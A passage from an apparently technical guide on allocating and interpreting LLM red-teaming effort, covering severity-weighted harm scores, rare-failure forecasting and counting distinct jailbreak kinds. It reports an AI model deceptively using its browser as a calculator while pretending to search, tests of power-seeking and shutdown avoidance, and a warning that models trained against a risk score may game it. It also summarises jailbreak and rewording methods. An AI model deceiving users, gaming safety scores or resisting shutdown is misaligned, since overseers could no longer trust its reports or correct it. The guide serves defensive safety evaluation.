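Smoothing accounts for most of the improvement. Pooling across questions helps mainly when there are few attempts per question. The comparison slightly favours the two simpler rules, because Shen and colleagues tuned them on the test data but fixed the pooled rule's settings in advance. The pooled rule also beat an adapted version of TS-Neyman at all four budgets they tried. But it achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction with 8 attempts per question and a little more than half with 64, because it used part of the budget to estimate the variances.

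Their paper also deals with a subtler problem in combining a pilot with later results. If the company adds all its attempts together, categories with unusually low pilot results get fewer new attempts than those with unusually high results, so their errors are less likely to be corrected and the combined average tends to be slightly too low. To avoid this, the company can calculate one average from the pilot and another from the new attempts, and combine them with weights it chose before the pilot. Every category then needs at least one new attempt, which is another reason not to drop the weapons category.

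A team can also guess the variances without testing the target at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a smaller, cheaper model each question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers disagree. They then use the agreement rate p within each group to decide how many of the target's answers to have people check:

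mₕ ∝ Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + δ)

Here mₕ is the number of answers to check in group h, Nₕ is the group's size, and the constant δ, set at 0.75, stops any group from losing nearly all its share. The method needed 22.9% fewer checked answers on average than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

The square root can never exceed 0.5, so an offset of 0.75 pulls the division strongly towards one based on size alone. Applied to the company's pilot with equal weights, this cautious rule would give about 310, 269, 228 and 192 attempts. In one of the paper's comparisons, its squared error was 83.7% of that from random selection, compared with 82.8% for the ideal rule and 90.9% for an equal division among the groups. A team can therefore move some way from the theoretical optimum with little extra error. The method depends on the same questions being difficult for both the cheaper model and the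 target. A small model without a company's filters may be a poor guide to which attacks will get through them.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that a rule designed for a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of observations for each group. If the company reserved 100 attempts for weapons and divided the other 900 by Neyman allocation, the standard error of the average would rise only from 0.63 to 0.65 percentage points. Whether 100 is enough depends on how much damage a weapons violation could do, which the success rates do not measure.

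## Weighting categories by severity and exposure

Rules that maximise violations count help with a weapon and help with a fraudulent email as one success each. A company that wants to reduce harm can instead estimate the expected harm from each category:

expected harmᵢ = eᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here eᵢ is the category's exposure per month, pᵢ its success rate and sᵢ its average severity. Severity has no natural unit, so the company might give one harassing message a severity of 1 and rate everything else against it. Anything rated 10 must then be ten times as bad as that message.

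### Where the numbers come from

The pilot supplies the success rates, but they have to match how the company counts exposure. If the company counts single messages, it needs the single-attempt rate. If it counts attackers who each try 50 times, it needs the best-of-50 rate.

A company can estimate exposure from its usage logs. Serious attempts to violate a policy are rare, so a simple random sample of conversations would contain few of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) solves a similar problem for online content by sampling risky and widely viewed items more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. A company could sample its chat logs in the same way.

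Some logs record violations instead of attempts. Those figures already equal exposure times success rate, so multiplying them by a measured attack success rate would count the success rate twice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for ChatGPT, along with results on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows six of the nine categories for GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model.

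| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Violations per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

In the tests, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The order of the nine categories was still fairly similar in the tests and in real use, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, the tests were a poor guide to the size of the differences between categories, and they showed no failures on nonviolent wrongdoing, although violations of that kind did occur in real use.

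A company that hasn't launched its product has no usage logs, but it could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues also had models answer messages from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The estimates differed from real violation rates by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. An error of that size matters little if severities differ by factors of hundreds, but the error could be larger for a bank, whose customers may behave differently from ChatGPT users.

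Severity depends mostly on expert judgement, and several published scales can help. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades an AI agent's actions on seven levels, by whether they were reversible, reached another party or gave the agent extra privileges. One defence had an attack-success rate of zero but still let the agent leak information to another party. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) sets severity from the attack's category and its success score, and lets a human reviewer change the result. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how bad a harm would be separately from how likely it is for a particular user, since advice to take on a large debt is more dangerous for someone with no income.

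These scales rank violations, but a violation at level 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one at level 3. The company has to decide how many times worse one level is than another before it can multiply severity by anything, and people may disagree about those ratios even if they agree on the ranking.

### Scoring the pilot

Suppose all four categories have equal exposure, and the company sets the severities at 3 for fraud, 1 for harassment, 10 for self-harm and 1,000 for weapons. The table gives each category's score, first with the measured success rate and then with the upper 95% limit on that rate.

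| Category | Severity | Measured rate | Score | Upper limit | Score at upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 39.6% | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 17.4% | 0.2 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 7.0% | 0.7 |
| Weapons | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | about 3% | 30 |

Weapons moves from last place to first. If the company divided its 1,000 remaining attempts in proportion to the scores, fraud would get 750 and weapons none under the first set, while fraud would get 37 and weapons 936 under the second. The limit for weapons comes from the rule of three, and the Wilson limit of 3.7% would give a score of 37.

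The weapons score of 30 is a reason to test that category, because it mostly reflects how little the company knows about it. The company already knows that fraud attacks often work, so the fraud score is mainly a reason to fix the chatbot. Ordinary testing would lower the weapons score slowly. If all 1,000 attempts went to weapons and none succeeded, the upper limit would fall to about 0.27% and the score to 2.7, still higher than the score for fraud. Lowering it to 0.9 would take more than 3,300 attempts without a success.

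The ranking also depends on the severities. At the upper limits, weapons comes first if its severity is above about 40. With a severity of 10 it would score 0.3 and come third, and with a severity of one million it would score 30,000 and make the other three categories irrelevant. At the measured rate of zero, weapons comes last whatever its severity. Using measured rates, self-harm overtakes fraud if its severity is above 45, so anyone who thinks that encouraging a suicidal user is more than 15 times as bad as helping with one fraudulent email would rank self-harm above fraud.

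A company can test how much its choice of weights affects the ranking. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' memory, multiplied its weights by 1,000 sets of random factors between 0.5 and 2. If the company changed its severities by factors in that range, fraud would always rank first at the measured rates, and weapons would always rank first at the upper limits. But reasonable people could disagree about the severity of a weapons violation by far more than a factor of two, so the company should try a much wider range.

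Unequal exposure can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the company expects 1,000 fraud attempts a month, 500 for harassment, 200 for self-harm and one for weapons. At the upper limits, the scores become about 1,190 for fraud, 87 for harassment, 140 for self-harm and 30 for weapons, which puts weapons last. If the one weapons attempt is instead one attacker who tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 78%, assuming independent attempts. The weapons score would then be about 780, second to fraud.

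Past logs are an especially weak guide to exposure in the weapons category, because a few determined people account for most of the danger and more may arrive once a working attack becomes public. Exposure then depends partly on success rate, since a higher success rate attracts more attempts.

### Grading each response

A single severity score for a whole category can hide large differences within it. Suppose 20 of the 30 successful fraud attacks had a severity of 1 and the other 10 had a severity of 7, for an average of 3. A fix that stopped only the severity-1 attacks would cut the ASR from 30% to 10%, but expected harm would fall only from 0.9 to 0.7.

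Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, avoid this problem by grading every response. They put 200 biology and chemistry questions to each of 12 commercial models. A judge model scored each answer out of 100 for completeness, practicality, how easy the required resources were to obtain and how far it went beyond public sources. They calculated expected harm by multiplying the share of questions answered by the average severity of the answers.

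GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 89.5%, with an average severity of 77.1. Multiplying answer rate by severity gives almost the same expected harm for both models (69.6 and 69.0), although DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered less often and gave more harmful answers. Jin and colleagues therefore report answer rate and severity separately and oppose reducing a model's dangerous capabilities to one number. They also found that the judge's severity scores averaged 18.4 points above those of three human experts, so they use the scores to rank models rather than to measure absolute risk.

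### A risk-adjusted score for financial services

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, combine severity with several other factors. Their test has 989 prompts in seven risk areas, including market abuse, fraud and discrimination in lending. Three judge models label each response as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. With the paper's settings, a response scores

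0.5A − 0.5H × w × (1 − 0.2d) − 0.1D

A is the share of judges who saw a safe alternative, and H is the share who saw a harmful disclosure. The judges who saw harm rate its severity as low (1/3), medium (2/3) or high (1), and w is the average of their ratings. The share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer is d, and D measures disagreement among the judges on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score is the average score over all prompts, and higher is better. If the judges all agree, a highly severe disclosure scores −0.5, or −0.4 with a disclaimer. A plain refusal scores 0, and a safe alternative scores 0.5.

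The researchers tested nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters. If a prompt failed, an attacker model rewrote it using the judges' feedback. The table shows results for four of the models after five rounds.

| Model | ASR by prompt | Risk-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.1% | −0.271 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 95.9% | −0.266 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 98.9% | −0.304 |
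| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | −0.341 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is clearly safer than Nemotron-3-Nano by ASR alone, but their risk-adjusted scores are almost the same and slightly favour Nemotron. Dividing each model's score by its ASR gives a loss of about 0.34 per successful attack for Qwen and 0.28 for Nemotron, which suggests that Qwen's failures were more severe. Safe alternatives and disagreements also affect the scores, however. The adjustment is also useful when nearly every attack works. The last two models have the same ASR, but Qwen3-8B has a noticeably worse risk-adjusted score.

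Other features make the score less useful for planning tests. A highly severe disclosure counts only three times as much as a mild one, and that range is too narrow to reflect the difference in severity between harassment and weapons. The score also has no term for exposure. Dimino and colleagues report results by model rather than by risk area, so a bank can't use them to choose between testing fraud and testing market abuse.

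As in Franco's tests of Claude models, the largest categories influence the total most. Fraud has 379 of the 989 prompts (38%), while false or misleading information has 59 (6%).

### A separate budget for the gravest categories

The alternative is to leave the most severe categories out of the calculation and give them their own budget. The product must then pass a test in each of these categories before release, regardless of its results in other categories.

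Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a large exercise of this kind at Anthropic. They built filters to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then invited 405 people to attack the filtered model, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this one domain. At 15 minutes per attempt, that is enough time for 12,000 attempts, 12 times the company's whole remaining budget.

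The researchers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a domain, rather than measuring an attack success rate. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps. Testers had to get answers to ten such questions. No tester got all ten answered with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best result was six out of ten.

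Testers extracted some harmful information, so an ordinary ASR would not have been zero. The result also applies to a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. One report first appeared to show a successful attack, but a software error had let some text through after the filter flagged it. The error was a good reason to test the whole product as well as the filter.

Current company frameworks also single out the most severe risks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers and to keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming and bug bounties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*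 sets capability thresholds for severe risks and rules out deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

A model that crosses one of these capability thresholds must have safeguards, but the company still has to decide how hard those safeguards must be to break. The rules can also change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

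### The case for each approach

Scores make trade-offs explicit. Anyone who thinks 1,000 is the wrong severity for weapons can change it and see how the plan changes. But a score of 30 can look like a measurement when it is a guess multiplied by an upper limit. Publishing the three factors separately, with a range for each, makes it clearer how uncertain the score is.

A total score also lets improvements in one category offset failures in another. If the company cut its fraud rate from 30% to 10%, expected harm would fall by 0.6. If weapons violations had a severity of 1,000, that would offset a rise in the weapons rate from zero to 0.06%, or six successes in 10,000 attempts. Many people would reject that exchange, and a separate pass mark prevents it. The company also wouldn't have to decide whether a weapons violation is a thousand or a million times as bad as harassment.

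Thresholds still depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose which categories are grave enough and what counts as a pass. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate, and allows different ways of making it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, advises companies to set decision rules that link test results to actions such as blocking a release. Even a precise rule can be too lenient. If the company required 600 weapons attempts without a success, a chatbot that failed on average once in 1,000 attempts would pass 55% of the time.

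A threshold for weapons also doesn't determine how to divide the remaining effort among fraud, harassment and self-harm. Scores work better for those three, because each had failures in the pilot and their severities differ by at most a factor of ten.

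## Estimating rare failures within a known category

A company that sets a separate pass mark for weapons has to show that its chatbot almost never fails in that category. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent attacks, all unsuccessful. The exact number is 2,995. The table gives the exact number of attacks for this and other rates, and the number of failures each rate would still produce in ten million uses.

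| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no success | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 10 |

With professional testers at $50 per attempt, the last row would cost about $150 million and give only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring a rare rate takes even more attempts. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about ten million attempts, enough to observe around 100 failures.

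Companies won't make that many attempts by hand, so they have to learn more from each one. They also have to decide whose failure rate to estimate.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Williams and colleagues estimate how often an unreleased model will violate policy in ordinary use by replaying a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counts the violations. When a content category later became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

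OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for a kind of cheating in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product.

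OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

A low failure rate in ordinary use also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 2,995 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The company therefore can't conclude from its 2,995 clean attempts that an attacker who makes the same number is unlikely to succeed.

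*SCARCE* (2026) links the two rates by treating a chatbot's users as a large harmless majority and a small hostile minority. If a fraction η of messages comes from attackers, the overall rate is

(1 − η) × ordinary rate + η × attacker's rate

Suppose ordinary messages produce a weapons violation once in a million, one message in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and 5% of attackers' messages succeed. Ten million messages would then produce about ten violations from ordinary users and five from attackers. If a working attack became public, attackers might send ten times as many messages and succeed half the time, causing about 500 violations, while ordinary users would still cause about ten. The company should therefore report the two rates separately, because the attackers' contribution can change quickly.

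An automated search for the strongest attack does not measure either rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use. It can also miss common failures if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck on a mediocre attack.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures too rare to show up in a small test. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether a response broke the policy, so it can miss large differences in this probability. A model may refuse two queries when a tester tries each once, even though one would elicit the behaviour once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

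The next step is to rank the queries by elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest value is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). The company wants to estimate Q(1,000,000), the likely elicitation probability of the most dangerous query among a million.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

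ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

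A straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log₁₀ Q by the same factor. Suppose the company measures 1,000 weapons queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.001%. For simplicity, the table uses the line through these two values alone. Between them, −log₁₀ Q falls from 5 to 3, so the factor is 3/5, or 0.6.

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
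|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% | Forecast |

Among a million queries, the most dangerous one would succeed about 22% of the time. If users send each of the million queries once, the whole tail adds up to about nine violations. If the company had tried its 1,000 queries once each, it would almost certainly have seen no violations and could have concluded only that the rate was below about 0.3%.

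The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the most dangerous query in the sample had an elicitation probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 22% to 0.9%. Using ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude trained to answer all requests wrote 100,000 queries asking for help with each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, and in one test for up to 500,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now old. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores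 instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. An underestimate may lead a company to release an unsafe product.

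Forecasts were more accurate when the unwanted behaviour was less rare. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability on a single question were off by an average of only 0.06 orders of magnitude.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's output probabilities without generating any responses. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a more realistic check. They sampled 100 to 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was just 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, a few hundred responses per query can reveal only fairly common failures,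 so this check provides little evidence about one-in-a-million cases.

The forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. The researchers used them to choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, they picked the attacker that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time. Always choosing the attacker that was more often the better choice would have been right 54% of the time. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

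### When the sample misses part of the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. For all 11 open models they tried, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 messages to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

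The forecast error has three parts. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous part comes from a rare kind of query missing from the sample, because this always makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one weapons query in 5,000 is in a language the company hasn't tested, and half of those queries produce violations. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have an 82% chance of containing none in that language. In that case, the company would still forecast about nine violations per million queries, but the queries in that language alone would cause 100 per million. More careful curve-fitting wouldn't help, because the sample would contain no information about that language.

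This may explain why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates. Their queries about each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than real users' messages. A company that generates its own weapons queries this way could get a line that fits its data very closely but describes only the queries its generator produces.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its rare failures become easier to predict. In a game where models of up to 8 billion parameters had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for the smallest model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. A company that tries this should check the result with a measure it didn't use in training.

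### Testing where failure is likely

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester deliberately makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the population of interest and q(x) its probability in the test, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) of a success:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ success(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1% of weapons messages ask the chatbot to continue a story, and the company suspects that these are the riskiest. It makes 500 attempts with stories and 500 with other messages. Each success with a story has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each success with another message has 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If ten story attempts succeed and no others do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 messages would probably have produced no successes.

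The company has now measured the risk from stories fairly well but knows little about the other 99% of messages. Zero successes in 500 of those messages is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, which is 30 times the overall estimate. A single success among them would have raised the overall estimate elevenfold. Importance sampling works well if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are, but otherwise it can give an estimate that is too low.

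*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). The models were very small, with one to four layers. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The main alternative, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity without searching for failures, did worse but still beat random sampling.

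Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an estimation method if the tester can calculate the weights. This is hard for a chatbot because nobody knows the probability that a real user will write a particular message. The story example avoids the problem by using only the share of messages of each type, which a company can estimate from its logs. Williams and colleagues suggest similar reweighting to extend their replays to rarer failures.

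Kim and colleagues automated the search for risky inputs, although they studied wrong answers to school mathematics problems instead of policy violations. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to create about 100,000 versions. Failures were highly concentrated, and in one problem 82% of a model's mistakes involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts with random versions, identifies the details that failures share, and then picks those details more often. It keeps some of the original random sampling so that no single failure has an enormous weight in the estimate.

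For one model and problem, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision, and in another case about four times fewer. The larger figure is optimistic because it uses the combination of settings that turned out to work best. The program also cannot start learning until it finds a failure, and Kim and colleagues left out model-problem pairs where failures were too rare. The program would have the same difficulty with the company's weapons category, where none of 100 attempts succeeded.

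### Rare responses to a single query

A model that usually refuses a request may still give a harmful answer if it is asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but across 10,000 random responses per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

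The researchers avoid generating 10,000 responses every time by creating an unsafe version of the model, altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They sample from this version and reweight the results. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

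The method could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found took a lot of computation to measure. But it requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model through an API can't use it. Such a company could instead concentrate its repeated attempts on promising queries. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries unlikely to rank among the most dangerous. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests every prompt lightly and then distributes extra runs to find failures that the light test missed.

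Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of repetitions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. For one hateful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A company that tests one phrasing thousands of times may therefore get a precise estimate that applies to few other wordings.

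The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, with good results. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, putting 30% in the evaluation set and 70% in the set to be forecast. Nearly every request would then have had versions in both sets, which would make this a much easier test than forecasting requests of an unfamiliar kind.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

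A tester without access to the weights can estimate the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into several less rare ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this by grading how extreme each response is. They start with random prompts and keep those that drew the most extreme responses. They then generate similar prompts, keep only those that reach the same level, and raise the required level again. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the overall probability. If 10% pass the first stage, 10% of the next set pass the second, and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

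Researchers used as few as 200 prompts per estimate to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. Length is an unusually convenient measure because every response has one. A weapons test would need a judge to grade how close each response comes to giving real help. If nearly all responses are identical refusals, the tester can't tell which prompts to keep.

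The prompts in this study were also artificial strings of tokens drawn from another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities changed substantially when the researchers used a different model to produce the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a failure will occur in real use.

All these shortcuts give up the definite limit on the failure rate that plain sampling provides. The 2,995 clean attempts support such a limit, provided that they are independent, represent the right population and are judged reliably. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier rare-event methods produce estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing estimation methods that can penalise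 underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a category where false reassurance is the greater danger.

### False alarms among rare failures

None of these methods works if the judge's false alarms outnumber the failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, an automatic estimate would be about 1,000 times too high.

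Forecasts based on the highest scores are especially vulnerable to this problem, because picking the ten highest-scoring queries out of 1,000 also tends to pick the queries that confuse the judge. For instance, a keyword check may count a refusal as a failure because it mentions the keyword. Before fitting a line, the company should have an expert read the flagged responses to those ten queries, which might take an afternoon.

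## Finding kinds of failure that no category names

If all 30 successful fraud attempts in the company's pilot exploited one weakness, another 1,000 attempts might produce 300 more successes without revealing a second weakness. A team that wants to learn how its chatbot fails, including in ways its list of categories doesn't mention, has to count kinds of failure instead of successful attempts.

The two counts can differ greatly. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) had several attacker models each write 1,024 attacks against a small open model. They grouped the successful attacks by meaning and counted the groups.

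| Attacker | Success rate | Kinds of successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1, an existing attacker | 7.4% | 75 |
| GFN, an earlier method that aims for variety | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFN, the new method | 92.6% | 134 |

The first attacker produced about 940 successes of only three kinds. Jailbreak-R1 produced about 75, nearly all different from one another, so an engineer would learn far more from it despite its much lower success rate.

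Finding more kinds of failure also led to better repairs. When the researchers trained the target to refuse GFN's attacks, Stable-GFN still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFN's attacks instead, GFN's success rate fell to 0.03%. The two attackers had produced about the same number of successful attacks to train on.

### Grouping successes into kinds

A program can group attacks by comparing their embeddings, usually on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A simple "greedy" method takes the attacks in order and adds each one to an existing group if it is similar enough to that group's first member. Otherwise, the attack starts a new group.

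Suppose attacks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C also 0.8, and A and C only 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, a program that starts with A groups B with it but puts C in a separate group, so it finds two kinds of attack. If it starts with B, it puts all three in one group and finds one kind. With a threshold of 0.85, it puts each attack in its own group and finds three kinds.

Real counts also depend on the threshold. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks that combine text and images, reports that the share of redundant prompts for one attack method fell from 1.76% at a similarity threshold of 80% to 0.22% at 90%. Kwon and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used 0.75, so their counts of unique attacks aren't directly comparable.

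A near-duplicate test with a strict cutoff can miss repetition, because attacks can follow the same template in different words and stay below it. In Tava's training runs, attacks lost more than a third of their variety, but a test with a cutoff of 0.95 flagged only 13% to 21% of them as near-duplicates.

The choice of grouping method can matter even more than the threshold. Kwon and colleagues grouped 79 successful attacks from Jailbreak-R1 in three ways. Greedy grouping and a network method each produced 78 groups, while HDBSCAN, which forms groups only from dense clusters and leaves out isolated attacks, produced eight. Stable-GFN's 976 successful attacks formed 107 groups with greedy grouping, 88 with the network method and 81 with HDBSCAN, so it ranked first under all three.

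Rankings of attackers may therefore stay the same even when a change of threshold alters the counts. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), which compares programs that search for errors in AI reasoning systems, found this too. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the strongest older program's count from 5,910 to 6,590, but the best new program's count was nearly twice as high at every threshold.

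The program also has to compare the right material. *PHANTOM* left out attacks that put the harmful request in an image and use a standard text prompt, because comparing only the text would make them look nearly identical. The company should define a kind of failure in a way that suits its purpose. One sensible definition is that two successful attacks are the same kind if the same fix would stop both. The company could group the successes automatically, have a person merge or split the doubtful groups, and report the number of groups at two or three similarity thresholds.

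### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the company makes 200 attempts and finds 12 kinds of failure, five of which appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is

number of kinds seen once / number of attempts = 5/200 = 2.5%

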